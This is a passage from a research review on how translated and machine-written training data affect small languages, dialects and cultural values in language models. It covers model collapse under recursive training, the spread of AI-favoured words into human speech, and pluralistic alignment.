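The clearest result comes from *WAON* (2025), which compares models that match pictures with Japanese text. Further training on captions translated from English lowered accuracy on a test of Japanese culture from 87.8 to 76.8 percent, while training on captions originally written in Japanese raised it to 95.1 percent. The original Japanese captions mentioned Japanese cultural concepts 5 to 12 times as often as the translated ones.

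Limkonchotiwat and colleagues wrote 28,098 Thai instruction examples by hand and mixed them with translated ones. They kept the totals equal, comparing, for instance, 30,000 translated examples with a mixture of 15,000 translated and 15,000 native ones. The mixtures did better in 31 of 42 comparisons with one base model, 41 with another and 28 with a third. Some of the tests covered the same professional fields as the native data, which gave the mixtures an advantage. A language model graded many of the answers, and its scores agreed only weakly with Thai annotators' rankings.

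CARE comes closer to measuring values because it scores social norms and opinions separately from facts. Native speakers rated how well answers, most of them written by models, suited the culture, and the researchers used these ratings for preference tuning. Scores on norms rose in all 12 combinations of four models and three languages, though sometimes by very little.

The researchers also tried general preference data that did not focus on culture. The table shows average scores out of 10 across all categories of the Chinese questions.

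| Model | Before tuning | Translated, general | Native, general | Native, cultural (CARE) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 6.49 | 6.38 | 6.13 | 6.90 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 7.29 | 7.55 | 7.00 | 7.61 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.78 | 4.16 | 3.28 | 4.89 |
| Mistral 7B | 3.53 | 3.31 | 3.69 | 3.61 |

With three of the four models, the cultural data did best and the native general data did worse than the translated data, although the native general dataset was also somewhat smaller. The subject of the questions therefore seems to have mattered more than whether the data was native, and native questions about a topic like spreadsheets would probably teach a model little about Chinese norms.

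Values can also pass from one language to another inside a model. *Cultural Learning-Based Culture Adaptation of Language Models* (2025) used English data to move models towards the values of particular countries. On average, the models' answers to questions in the local language also moved closer to those countries' survey responses. This is useful for developers who have little local text, but carefully written Māori instructions may not be enough to shape a model's values if most of them come from its English data. In *From Surveys to Narratives* (2025), training on survey answers had the side effect of making one model worse at factual exam questions and another better.

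There is little direct causal evidence for small languages. The comparisons above cover Thai, Arabic, Chinese and Japanese, and the experiment that tracked opinions during training used English. No study appears to have had speakers and a teacher model answer the same questions in a small language, trained a separate model on each set of answers, and compared both models with the speakers' own views.

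### Wikipedia as a source of local culture in UPDESH

Instead of having speakers write everything, developers can give the teacher model local text to work from. The largest attempt for Indian languages is *UPDESH*, a dataset of 9.5 million instruction examples in English and 13 Indian languages, including Hindi, Bengali, Assamese and Odia. Chitale, Gumma and colleagues released it in September 2025 and revised it in January 2026.

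About 7.3 million of the examples are English reasoning exercises and their translations. Chitale and colleagues argue that maths and logic depend little on culture, so translation is good enough. Their argument is plausible for algebra but less so for exercises about everyday life, given what Alhanai and colleagues found in Winogrande.

For the other 2.2 million examples, the researchers gave the model Qwen3 235B a Wikipedia page in the target language. The model wrote questions about the page and answered them, turned its facts into a story, or wrote a conversation between two characters. They also searched Wikipedia's categories for the culture of India and each of its states, and collected 26,800 items on festivals, food, arts, architecture and religious practice. These items produced about 374,000 questions and answers, or 4 percent of the dataset.

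Automatic filters removed less than 2 percent of most parts of the data. They removed 17 percent of the translations from English, and Assamese lost the most because the model often wrote Bengali instead.

Fifteen native speakers rated 2,000 examples in five languages on scales from 0 to 2. Only 27 of about 10,000 ratings were zero. GPT-4o's ratings of the same examples matched theirs 96 to 98 percent of the time on toxicity, but only 45 to 60 percent of the time on qualities such as fluency and character consistency. All fifteen raters had university degrees, so their approval is weak evidence of how a farmer with a few years of schooling would react to the text.

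The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B and Phi-4 on UPDESH and on three existing datasets. The UPDESH versions scored highest on 7 of 12 tests with Llama and 8 with Phi-4. They also trained the models on each part of UPDESH separately. The scores below are averages out of 100.

| Training data | Llama, understanding | Llama, generation | Phi-4, understanding | Phi-4, generation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
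| No further training | 28.6 | 12.7 | 56.2 | 28.6 |
| Translated reasoning only | 41.5 | 8.2 | 56.8 | 1.8 |
| Wikipedia-based only | 48.5 | 19.7 | 59.2 | 32.0 |
| Both | 44.0 | 32.3 | 59.2 | 32.7 |

The much smaller Wikipedia-based part did better on every measure, which Chitale and colleagues take as evidence that text based on local sources is better than plain translation. But the generation tests consisted of translation and summarisation, and only the Wikipedia-based part included practice at those tasks, so some of its advantage is unrelated to culture.

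A further test used practical questions like those Indian communities ask. GPT-4o judged 91,982 pairs of answers from seven versions of Phi-4, and the researchers converted the results into Elo ratings, which rise when a model wins. A version trained on shorter passages from UPDESH came first with 1,696. The version trained on IndicAlign, an older dataset that also draws on Wikipedia, followed with 1,659, ahead of the standard UPDESH version at 1,607. The test did not clearly favor either translated reasoning or Wikipedia-based text, because the model trained only on translated reasoning had a higher rating than the one trained only on Wikipedia-based text (1,537 to 1,483) but won a smaller share of its comparisons.

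None of these tests compared the models' values with those of Indian speakers. Chitale and colleagues also acknowledge that Wikipedia does not document many customs, so the dataset may favour well-documented urban practices over rural and minority ones. A model trained on it might describe a famous temple festival well but fail to describe how villagers divide up the work for their own festival.

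### One language, several value systems

A single language may carry several sets of values. Sahu and colleagues recorded which places the cultural content in CulturaX was about. In Portuguese, 74 percent of the content with a known location concerned Brazil and 11 percent Portugal. In Arabic, Egypt led with 19 percent, followed by Saudi Arabia with 11 percent and Morocco with 6 percent. A request for "Arabic values" has no single right answer, and a model will probably respond with the values of the countries that produce the most text.

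Small language communities can be divided too. Among Romansh speakers, the Engadine is traditionally Protestant, while most of the Sursilvan-speaking area is Catholic. Views may also differ with age, income or politics, and a speaker who has moved to Zurich may have more in common with German-speaking neighbours than with cousins back home.

This weakens the claim that translated text must bring in foreign values, because people who speak different languages can share many values. Sahu and colleagues also cite a 2025 study that found no correlation between a model's ability in a language and its cultural alignment, so text in the right language does not guarantee alignment either. But the objection makes another danger more serious. If a teacher model writes every conversation from one idea of what Romansh speakers believe, its text may misrepresent many of them, even if the Romansh is good.

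### Minorities behind a national average

Averaging survey answers creates a similar problem. Suppose half the people in a country answer 1 to a question about divorce and the other half answer 10. The average is 5.5. Under the rule that Kazemi and colleagues used, a model that always answers 5 makes no error, even though nobody gave that answer, while a model that gives either group's real answer counts as wrong.

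Some later studies avoid this mistake by comparing the full range of answers. This comparison still doesn't show whether a model represents a minority, because a small group barely affects the national figures. If developers adjusted a Kurdish model until it matched survey results for Turkey as a whole, they could move it away from the views of Kurdish speakers while its score improved.

The alternative is to ask the speakers themselves, but the World Values Survey interviews people in each country's official languages. Kazemi and colleagues included a language only if at least 175 people had answered in it. For Sutsilvan, which may have as few as 1,000 speakers, reaching that number could mean interviewing about one speaker in six.

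## Repeated training on model output and the loss of rare forms

A single round of training on machine-written Romansh more than halved a student model's score in Sutsilvan. If developers trained a second model on that student's output, and a third on the second's, the losses could grow into model collapse, where the output eventually bears little resemblance to the original text. Most of the evidence of model collapse comes from laboratory experiments in English, and the results depend heavily on how much authentic text stays in the training data.

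### Chance

Suppose speakers use a dialect word for a concept with share p, and a model reproduces that share perfectly. If the model's synthetic text mentions the concept n times, the probability that the dialect word never appears is:

(1 − p)^n

If a word has a 1 percent share and the concept is mentioned 200 times, the chance that the word never appears is 0.99^200, or about 13 percent. With 2,000 mentions it is about two in a billion. The chance depends on how often the text mentions the concept, so even a large corpus can lose the dialect word for an uncommon farm tool. The formula treats each mention as a separate draw, but in real text a few writers may supply most uses of a rare word, which makes it easier to lose.

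Riis (2026), in *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems*, compares this process to the loss of rare gene variants in a small population. A word's expected share stays the same from one round to the next, so chance alone does not favour the standard. But a word cannot come back if the next model trains only on text without it. Riis proved this for simple models that give unseen words a probability of zero. Large language models rarely do that, and they may remember a word from earlier training.

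Chance is also slow to destroy overall variety. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think*, consider a simple model in which each round copies the previous one with random errors. The expected number of rounds until a single form remains is proportional to the amount of data multiplied by its entropy, a measure of variety. This would be trillions of rounds for all the text on the web, and millions for the 4.4 million words of Sutsilvan in the Romansh experiment. Chance therefore puts a small language's rare words at risk long before its overall variety.

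### Bias

Suppose each round of training halves the odds that the model uses a dialect form instead of the standard one. A form with a 10 percent share starts with odds of 1 to 9. Over three rounds the odds fall to 1 to 18, 1 to 36 and 1 to 72, which leaves a share of 1 in 73, or about 1.4 percent. After ten rounds the share is about 0.01 percent.

Generating more text does not help, because a larger sample has the same bias. Halving is only an illustration, and the real bias will vary by model and form. But the Romansh and Arabic results show that models often favour better-resourced varieties.

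Riis uses "selection" for the similar effect of publishers, rankings and filters that choose which text others see. Selection can protect unusual forms if it rewards them, but its direction may be hard to predict. *Position: the Stochastic Parrot in the Coal Mine* (Jarvis, Klein and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which GPT-2 came to favour right-leaning media after repeated training that began with a politically balanced set of US news.

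### Authentic text as an anchor

Developers can limit the loss by including authentic text at every round. If a is the authentic share of the training data, the share of a dialect form changes as follows:

p(t+1) = a·p(0) + (1 − a)·f(p(t))

Here p(0) is the form's share in authentic text, p(t) is its share after t rounds, and f is the effect of the model's bias. When the model halves the form's odds, f(p) = p / (2 − p). With 20 percent authentic text, a form that starts at 10 percent falls to 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 5.3 = 6.2 percent after one round.

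| Authentic text at each round | After 1 round | After 2 rounds | After 3 rounds | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.3% | 2.7% | 1.4% | 0% |
| 10% | 5.7% | 3.7% | 2.7% | 1.8% |
| 20% | 6.2% | 4.6% | 3.9% | 3.4% |
| 50% | 7.6% | 7.0% | 6.8% | 6.7% |

Any fixed share of authentic text stops the form from disappearing, but if the share is small, the form still loses most of its frequency. To keep the form at 9 percent, developers would need about 81 percent authentic text, unless they reduced the model's bias. The authentic text also has to contain the form, so government documents written in the standard would protect only the standard.

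### The experiments of 2023 and 2024

The best-known experiment is in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, by Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024). They trained OPT-125M, a small model from Meta, on English Wikipedia text, had it write continuations of the training passages, and trained the next model on those continuations. When they kept none of the original text, perplexity on real text rose from about 20 to 28, meaning the later models predicted it less well. When they included a random 10 percent of the original text in each round, performance fell only slightly.

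Perplexity is an average over all the words in a text, most of which are common, so a small change in perplexity can hide the loss of rare ones. The later models' output had a narrower range of likely text and also contained new errors, in passages that the first model would never have produced.

In *The Curious Decline of Linguistic Diversity*, Guo and colleagues measured diversity directly over six rounds with a larger version of OPT. Each cell in the table lists the scores for human text, the first model and the sixth. Higher scores mean more diversity.

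| Task | Distinct three-word sequences | Sentence structure | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| News summaries | 81.1 → 68.5 → 49.2 | 3.17 → 1.65 → 0.82 | 46.6 → 47.2 → 46.6 |
| Scientific abstracts | 75.0 → 48.3 → 29.5 | 4.52 → 3.80 → 4.10 | 40.4 → 39.4 → 37.1 |
| Stories | 70.6 → 44.2 → 38.6 | 4.84 → 4.23 → 1.96 | 43.7 → 41.4 → 42.5 |

Vocabulary and sentence structure became less varied, while the range of meanings changed little. The first model had trained only on human text, so repeated training on model output cannot explain its lower scores. In stories, most of the loss of distinct word sequences had already appeared in that model's output. Most of the loss in sentence structure came in later rounds.

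Adding new human-written stories at each round, enough to make up about a fifth of the training data, slowed the decline only slightly. Discarding the 20 percent of synthetic texts with the least acceptable grammar made the decline faster, probably because texts with common phrasing were more likely to pass the filter.

### Replacing or accumulating data

In these experiments, each new model trained mostly or entirely on the latest synthetic text, but on the web, older text usually stays available. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) compared the two situations by training small models from scratch on simple children's stories. They either replaced the previous data with each model's output or added the output to all the earlier data. The table shows each model's error on test stories, where lower is better.

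| Model | First round | Fourth round, data replaced | Fourth round, data accumulated |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 9 million parameters | 1.82 | 2.39 | 1.74 |
| Llama 2, 12 million | 2.06 | 2.72 | 1.94 |
| Llama 2, 42 million | 1.90 | 2.52 | 1.76 |
| Llama 2, 126 million | 1.71 | 2.23 | 1.59 |

The larger amount of data does not fully explain the difference. GPT-2's error still rose to 2.18 when the researchers replaced the old data with enough newly generated text to match the accumulated total. However, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the original stories, so the experiment did not start from human writing.

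Gerstgrasser and colleagues also proved that, in a simple statistical model, the error grows in proportion to the number of rounds when new data replaces old data. If the data accumulates instead, the error is the first-round error multiplied by the sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 and so on, which never exceeds about 1.64.

The proof assumes that each round adds random errors that average out to zero, but a steady preference for the standard does not average out. In the halving example, suppose each round adds as much synthetic text as there was authentic text at the start. The dialect form's share of the accumulated corpus falls from 10 percent to 5.6 percent after three rounds and 3.5 percent after ten. This is far slower than when synthetic text replaces everything, but the share keeps falling unless new authentic text keeps arriving. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) reviews studies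 in which regular additions of real data prevented collapse.

In an image experiment by Gerstgrasser and colleagues, models trained on photographs of faces still generated faces that differed in major features such as gender as data accumulated, but no longer seemed to generate glasses and accessories. They could still reconstruct glasses in a photograph they were given. A language model might similarly stop producing a dialect word but still be able to interpret it.

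By 2025 the debate was partly about definitions. Schaeffer and colleagues, some of whom had worked on the accumulation experiments, found eight definitions of model collapse in 28 papers. They considered total failure unlikely, because people don't delete existing web data after training a model. But they expected models to lose some rare data, and said it was unclear how much or how quickly. They knew of no work on how the choice between replacing and accumulating data affects this loss. The accumulation results are therefore reassuring about average performance but leave the question about dialects open.

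### Newer results in English, German and Turkish

*Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) tested repeated training on model output in English and two other languages. The experiment ran for ten rounds with two models of about 7 billion parameters, Llama 2 and Mistral. Each round produced 50,000 passages, and each new model started from the same pretrained version, so losses could pass from round to round only through the text.

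The study tracked 50 sentence constructions in English. With Llama 2, the rarest quarter of these kept 32 percent of their original diversity, while the most common quarter kept 88 percent. Constructions that depend on context, such as rhetorical questions, survived for an average of 4.2 rounds of training, compared with 8.7 for basic sentence patterns.

The researchers measured the proportion of regular word forms in all three languages. In English, *wringed* had replaced the rare past tense *wrung* by the third round, while the common form *went* mostly survived all ten rounds.

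| Language | Original text | After 10 rounds | After 10 rounds, with filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.62 | 0.87 | 0.71 |
| German | 0.48 | 0.70 | 0.55 |
| Turkish | 0.71 | 0.91 | 0.79 |

A larger model scored the passages on tests such as whether a reader could answer questions from them, and the filter kept the top-scoring 70 percent. This slowed the loss of irregular forms, whereas the grammar filter in the earlier story experiment had sped up the loss of diversity. A filter's effect seems to depend on what it selects for. One that tests whether a passage communicates its content might keep a dialect sentence that a grammar filter would reject, if the scoring model understands the dialect.

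This is the clearest evidence that repeated training reduces variation outside English, but German and Turkish both have plenty of text, and the experiment did not test whether standard forms replaced dialect ones. Regular forms are not necessarily standard, since *wringed* is regular but belongs to no standard.

In *Self-Training Doesn't Flatten Language*, Liu (2026) challenges the idea that rarity determines which features disappear. Liu tracked 17 features in five English models with up to 2.8 billion parameters during self-training, with no human text added after the start. In GPT-2, words like "however" and "moreover" more than doubled in frequency, while question marks fell by 92 percent and passives by 56 percent. Across the five models, a feature's rate of decline correlated more strongly with the complexity of the grammar it requires (0.54) than with its rarity (0.23).

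Some of the measurements are crude. Liu measured questions by counting question marks, and exclamation marks, which need no complex grammar, fell by 99 percent. Still, GPT-2's ratio of different words to total words rose by 10 percent while its questions almost vanished, so a developer who monitored only vocabulary would have seen an improvement. For a small language, losing questions could remove much of what makes text sound like conversation.

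### Conditions in a small language

A small language has less authentic text to anchor training, and what exists may cover few dialects or registers. Chang describes two ways the share of authentic text could fall. People who get poor results from AI in their language may switch to a larger language and write less in their own, and others may reuse synthetic text in teaching materials and public communication. Chang presents this as a proposition to test, and notes that new human writing or corrections could interrupt the process.

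Jarvis and colleagues argue that small languages may also accumulate synthetic text faster, because machine text costs little to produce in any language, while the amount of human writing online depends on a community's resources. They acknowledge that large languages might be affected first if the synthetic share were the same in all languages. The audits of web text described earlier contain evidence both for and against faster accumulation in small languages.

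Their multilingual evidence is preliminary. They used GPT-2 to score sentences in several languages and found that the distributions shifted and overlapped more after they added generated sentences. But GPT-2 learned mainly from English, so its difficulty with Albanian or Indonesian may reflect the model more than the languages. They also point out that users normally tell a multilingual model which language to write in. This helps keep the language in circulation, though a request for "Romansh" will not necessarily protect the Sutsilvan variety.

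**Unlabelled machine text.** Developers cannot keep a fixed share of authentic text if they do not know which text is authentic, which is a problem with text from the Slovak content farm and many small Wikipedias. If half of the supposedly authentic text were machine-made, a 50 percent share would actually be 25 percent. In the halving example, the dialect form would then settle at about 4 percent instead of 6.7 percent, assuming the hidden machine text has the same bias as the other machine text.

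If most developers use the same teacher model, its preferences will appear in most datasets. Using several teachers could help. *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025) finds that variety among models reduces the narrowing of ideas over repeated training. But different teachers may all favor the standard form of the language if they learned from similar web text.

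*When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) shows mathematically that a model can train entirely on another model's output without collapsing, if that other model learns only from stable sources. In the Romansh experiment, Gemini, the teacher, did not learn from the student, so the loss of Sutsilvan would grow only if a new teacher were trained on the student's output or similar text.

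### Laboratory recursion and the web

Laboratory experiments usually train each model on the previous model's output, often with no new human text. In practice, people keep writing, developers mix many sources, and new models are often larger than their predecessors. No study appears to have followed a small language through several generations of deployed models and traced a growing loss of dialect to earlier machine-generated text.

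The little evidence available from successive commercial models shows improvement rather than decline. Gemini 3 Pro wrote much better Puter and Surmiran than Gemini 2.5 Flash. The newer model may have been more capable overall or trained on more authentic Romansh, so the improvement does not rule out harm from synthetic text.

Researchers could test this process by extending the Romansh experiment over five or six rounds. They could compare models trained only on new synthetic text with models also given the original authentic text and models given newly written text at each round. Checking the output against the existing human translations would show which idioms declined and whether their forms were replaced by standard forms, forms from a neighbouring idiom or errors.

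## Whether speakers adopt the language of AI systems

A model that writes only standard Romansh changes the language only if speakers adopt its forms. A person might accept the model's wording in an email, then start writing that way without help, and eventually talk that way too. Experiments show that people accept AI wording, and there is some evidence that words that AI systems use unusually often have entered speech. Nearly all of this research concerns English, and no study appears to have followed dialect speakers as they began using AI.

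### Writing suggestions in India and the United States

In *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024) asked 60 Indians and 58 Americans to write four short texts in English: one about a favourite food, one about a favourite public figure, one about a favourite festival, and an email asking a boss for two weeks' leave. About half of the participants, chosen at random, wrote with GPT-4o, which suggested up to ten words whenever they paused. They could press a key to accept a suggestion or keep typing.

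The researchers converted each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its content and style, and measured how similar the Indian and American embeddings were. They also trained a classifier to predict each writer's country.

| Measure | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity of Indian and American texts (maximum 1) | 0.48 | 0.54 |
| Country guessed correctly, all texts | 90.6% | 83.5% |
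| Country guessed correctly, emails only | 82.9% | 60.0% |

Of the 65 people who wrote with AI, 36 were Indian, so a program that always guessed "Indian" would have been right about 55 percent of the time. The classifier did little better than that on the emails. Since a request for leave seldom mentions food or festivals, the AI had probably changed the style as well as the subject matter. Corrected grammar does not explain the result, because errors fell by similar amounts in both groups.

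The researchers compared AI-assisted texts from each country with unassisted texts from the other to find the direction of the shift. AI assistance moved Indian writing towards unassisted American writing by 0.22 standard deviations, and American writing towards unassisted Indian writing by 0.12.

The content changed too. An Indian who wrote about Diwali without AI described worshipping the goddess Laxmi and lighting earthen lamps. Another, who wrote with AI, did not mention worship and ended by describing a time of "happiness and warmth". The model's first suggestion for a festival was always Christmas, but few people accepted it. Three of the 24 Indians who wrote without AI chose Christmas, as did five of the 36 who wrote with it.

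On average, GPT-4o supplied 53 percent of the characters in the Indian texts and 42 percent of those in the American ones. Much of the convergence may therefore come from the model's own prose appearing in both. The statistical test also treated 6,960 pairs of texts as independent, although only 118 people wrote them, which makes the result look more certain than it is. The experiment lasted one session, and different people wrote with and without AI, so it does not show whether anyone wrote differently afterwards. People had a good reason to accept the suggestions, which cut writing time by about a third.

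It is harder to tell whether everyday writing has become more uniform. *Asymmetric Discourse Homogenization on Reddit Was a Text-Length Artifact* (Liu, 2026) withdrew an earlier finding that conservative Reddit users began to write more alike after ChatGPT's release. The original similarity measure rose with comment length, and average length had changed over the years. After correcting for length in six million comments, Liu found no reliable shift among conservative users over the full period, or among people who had posted both before and after the release. The same flaw is unlikely to explain the result from India and the United States, because those texts were similar in length.

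### AI-favoured words in English speech

Unscripted conversation is better evidence than writing that people have adopted a word, because writers can paste in words that are not part of their own vocabulary. *The Impact of Large Language Models in Academia* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2024) found that words typical of AI, such as "significant", were becoming more common in machine-learning papers and conference talks. Speakers may have scripted those talks with a chatbot, so later studies examined podcasts.

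The largest study is *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication* (Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues, 2024), which a later version extended to April 2026. It covers 824,634 podcast episodes that a classifier judged to be spontaneous conversation. The researchers compared each word with a baseline built from other words whose frequency had followed the same course before ChatGPT's release. In science and technology podcasts, "delve" was 44 percent more common than its baseline 13 to 18 months after the release. It rose by 9 percent in a general sample of podcasts and fell by 7 percent in sports podcasts.

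The rise in "delve" did not last. By the end of the period, its use in science and technology was 15 percent below the comparison. People had begun to recognise the word as a sign of AI writing, and newer models used it less. "Boast", "meticulous" and "showcase" remained more common. Of the 36 words that GPT models favoured most, 28 became more frequent, though the increase was clear for only 13.

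Anderson, Galpin and Juzek (2025), in *Model Misalignment and Language Change*, ran a smaller test on 22.1 million words from 17 podcasts, mostly about science and technology. Of 20 words associated with AI, 14 became more common, five of them significantly. Use of "crucial" fell by 25 percent and use of "realm" by 18 percent, both significantly. Synonyms of the AI words showed no overall trend. Anderson and colleagues leave open whether AI or ordinary language change caused the shifts.

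Yakura and colleagues tested whether interacting with a chatbot causes people to adopt its words, in an experiment with 496 native English speakers. Participants played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot that used one of two synonyms, such as "mug" instead of "cup". After three minutes of unrelated tasks, they described new pictures aloud with no chatbot present. They used the chatbot's word in 58 percent of cases and the alternative in 23 percent. Only 15 participants had noticed anything about the chatbot's vocabulary.

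This shows that a short exchange can influence a person's choice between two familiar words, at least for a few minutes. Many dialect speakers know both the dialect form and the standard one, so they make such choices all day. A chatbot that always used the standard form might influence them in the same way. But a dialect form, unlike "mug" or "cup", can mark someone as local, so speakers may be more reluctant to give it up.

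### Evidence beyond English

*AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages* (Juzek, 2026) looked for similar changes in news writing. Juzek had a GPT model complete half-sentences from 2020 and 2021 news, then compared its endings with the originals to find the 20 content words it overused most in each language. Between 2020–2021 and 2023–2024, these words became more common in 26 languages and less common in eight. Their frequency rose by an average of 15.1 percent, compared with a fall of 4.5 percent for words that the model and people used equally often.

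Many of the overused words had similar meanings. Verbs such as "emphasize" and "highlight" appeared on the lists of 24 languages, from Estonian to Chinese. This is evidence of convergence between languages. The results varied widely, with an increase of 89 percent in Romanian and a decrease of 33 percent in Persian. Because the mix of news sites changed over time and journalists may have published text that AI wrote, the study cannot show that anyone's own usage changed. Juzek calls for research on languages with less data.

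Bush, Minnaar and colleagues (2026) provide rare evidence from a small language community in *Beyond Bilingual*. They studied 42 students on the Caribbean islands of Curaçao and Aruba, where most people use Dutch, English, Spanish and a local creole called Papiamentu or Papiamento. The students mostly spoke the creole with family and friends, Dutch at university and English with AI.

Each student had two five-minute conversations with a chatbot, one about university life and one about local food and culture. English dominated both, but the combined share of messages in the creole and Spanish rose from 15 percent in the first to 24 percent in the second. Every student discussed the topics in the same order, and the chatbot opened each conversation in English, which may have encouraged students to continue in it.

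The researchers had instructed the chatbot to answer in the language the student had just used, but it sometimes used a different one. One student wrote in Papiamentu, and the chatbot replied in Spanish. The student then told it, in English, to speak Papiamentu. Repeated failures like this could push people towards a larger language even if they would rather not switch. However, the study measured which language students chose, not whether their Papiamentu changed.

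### AI compared with school and television

AI systems have some of the powers of a teacher and some of the limits of a television set.

| | School | Television | AI assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responds to each person | Yes | No | Yes |
| Corrects a person's language | Yes | No | Yes |
| Drafts text for people to use as their own | Rarely | No | Yes |
| Rewards or penalises usage | Yes | No | Only if an institution uses it to do so |
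| Brings people into contact with other speakers | Yes | No | No |

Earlier cases suggested five conditions under which a standard tends to displace dialects. AI comes closest to meeting the one about new areas of life. Asking a chatbot for medical advice is a new use of language, and the students in Curaçao and Aruba already chat with AI mostly in English. If phones offered to finish South Tyroleans' dialect messages in standard German, the standard would enter a kind of writing where dialect has become more common.

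Most communities associated the standard with education before AI, so this condition is often already met. The tests with German dialects showed that language models reproduce the prejudice, but it is unknown whether users pick it up from them. AI might even reduce the standard's prestige. Speakers seem to have avoided "delve" once it sounded like ChatGPT, and dialect could similarly become a sign that a person, not AI, wrote a message. Platzgummer and colleagues point out that more people accept a standard as the best form of a language than use it. Models might therefore reinforce other forms if people use those more often.

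It is not known whether institutions will use AI to enforce a language standard. A chatbot cannot itself fail a pupil or reject a job applicant, but schools could use one to mark essays and employers to sort applications. *Det koster ingenting. Det er derfor det er dyrt* (2026), an essay by Norwegian pupils, cites an official survey in which 90 percent of lower and upper secondary schools used AI tools in autumn 2025. That figure does not show how many used them to judge pupils' language.

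Software can also influence pupils without giving marks. The University of Agder's *Writing is a collaboration between pupils and machines* describes Norwegian pupils who accepted almost every change their writing program suggested, even wrong ones. Some had trouble setting the spellchecker to Bokmål or Nynorsk. A pupil with the wrong setting would see correct words in their own standard marked as errors. Public services could also penalise dialect by accident if residents had to get help through a council chatbot that could process only the standard language.

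There is no evidence that AI weakens local identity, but hardly anyone has studied the question. Such an effect could matter a great deal, since identification with the region was the best predictor of dialect use among the Swabian speakers. The students in Curaçao and Aruba show that people can use English with a chatbot and still speak the local language with their families.

AI text does not meet the condition of regular face-to-face contact. It might still affect conversation indirectly, through people who pick up a form from a chatbot and pass it on. Yakura and colleagues simulated a social network in which one highly connected source always used the same form, and the form spread even to members with no direct contact with the source. Real speakers may resist a form that sounds foreign to their village, but the simulation did not test this. Voice assistants are closer to conversation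 than text is, but their effect on dialect is also unknown.

On this evidence, AI is more likely to keep dialects out of new activities than to remove them from conversation at home. Its influence would probably grow if schools and employers began using it to judge people's language.

### How AI could support a dialect or small language

AI could also give people new uses for a dialect. Many people speak one fluently but have never learned to write it. A program that turned their speech into written dialect would let them write a letter or a story without first learning a spelling system. The South Tyrolean speech recogniser, which archivists use to transcribe dialect recordings on a large scale, writes standard German instead. It makes spoken dialect easier to search and translate, but it doesn't give people more to read in dialect.

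A tool that wrote dialect would have to settle on a spelling. Where no spelling is official, its choice could become a standard simply because everyone used the same program. Developers could reduce this risk by letting users choose among regional spellings and by learning from their corrections.

Chang's October 2026 paper on Hakka, a minority Chinese language in Taiwan, describes how AI could harm or help the language. If AI works better in Mandarin, Hakka speakers may switch to it for convenience without caring any less about Hakka. Even a system that works well in Hakka might favour one variety and make the others less visible. But good Hakka tools could help people find information, complete everyday tasks and publish new writing in the language. Learners who know only a little Hakka could start in Mandarin and be introduced to Hakka words and recordings as they go.

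The paper offers eight hypotheses but reports no data. One hypothesis is that when two services increase use equally, speakers will judge the one that preserves variation and gives the community a say to be more faithful to their culture. Chang is concerned about software that replaces other forms without being asked, but does not regard all standardisation as harmful, since people may ask for standard text when they need it.

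Hakka's history also suggests limits to how much AI can harm or help a language. Surveys from 2004, 2011 and 2016 linked Hakka's decline to television, migration away from Hakka areas and marriage between Hakka and non-Hakka parents. A chatbot cannot replace parents who speak the language to their children, but it could give those children more chances to use it later.

The study in Curaçao and Aruba offers modest support for this hope. Students wrote more in the creole and Spanish when the conversation turned to local food, and they reported being at least as comfortable switching languages with a chatbot as with a person. Better tools might still not lead to lasting use, because people often try a new program and then abandon it.

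### A study that could settle the question

Researchers would need to record the same speakers repeatedly, as Beaman did in Swabia, and compare people who use AI with people who do not. Simply comparing existing users with non-users would be misleading because users may be younger, more educated or more likely to work in a larger language, and any of these could affect their speech.

A better design would assign whole villages or groups of friends at random, since people in the same group influence one another. Some groups would receive an assistant that writes the standard, others one that writes their dialect, and the rest would receive none until the study ended. Researchers could not stop the last group from using other AI tools, so they would have to record everyone's AI use.

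Before the study began, the researchers would choose pairs of competing dialect and standard forms. They would then record participants talking with friends and collect messages written without AI help, at the start and every year for perhaps five years. The effect of the standard assistant on dialect use would be:

effect = change in the group with the assistant − change in the group without it

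Suppose dialect forms fell from 60 to 50 percent in the group with the assistant and from 60 to 56 percent in the group without it. The 4-point fall in the second group would represent levelling from other causes. Subtracting it from the 10-point fall in the first group would give the assistant's effect, a decrease of 6 percentage points.

Several further comparisons would help explain the result:

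- If AI were responsible, the decline should be greater for dialect forms that the assistant replaces than for those it leaves alone.
- A decline in assisted messages but not in conversation would mean that people were accepting the machine's wording without adopting it.
- If friends who never used the assistant also changed, its forms would be spreading from person to person.
- The groups with a dialect assistant would show whether AI could slow the decline, or whether everyone began to use the assistant's version of the dialect.

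## What this means for pluralistic alignment

An assistant may write in a person's own dialect and still offer only one set of opinions. Pluralistic alignment aims to design AI systems that serve people with different values, instead of training them on one averaged set of preferences. It depends on data that record how people differ, and synthetic data can remove those differences before alignment work begins.

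### Three forms of pluralism

*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore et al., 2024) distinguishes three ways a model can be pluralistic, and each needs different data.

| Form | What the model does | Data it needs | How synthetic data could defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overton | Presents all the reasonable answers to a question | A list of the views that people hold | The teacher model never writes some of the views |
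| Steerable | Answers faithfully from a perspective that the user names | Text in which people with that perspective explain it | The text contains the teacher's guess about those people |
| Distributional | Gives each answer as often as people in a population do | Survey answers and their frequencies | The teacher's frequencies dilute or replace people's |

The first form takes its name from the Overton window, the range of ideas the public considers acceptable. An answer counts as reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if a substantial part of the population agrees with it. Developers could find these answers by surveying people, grouping similar replies and dropping those with too little support.

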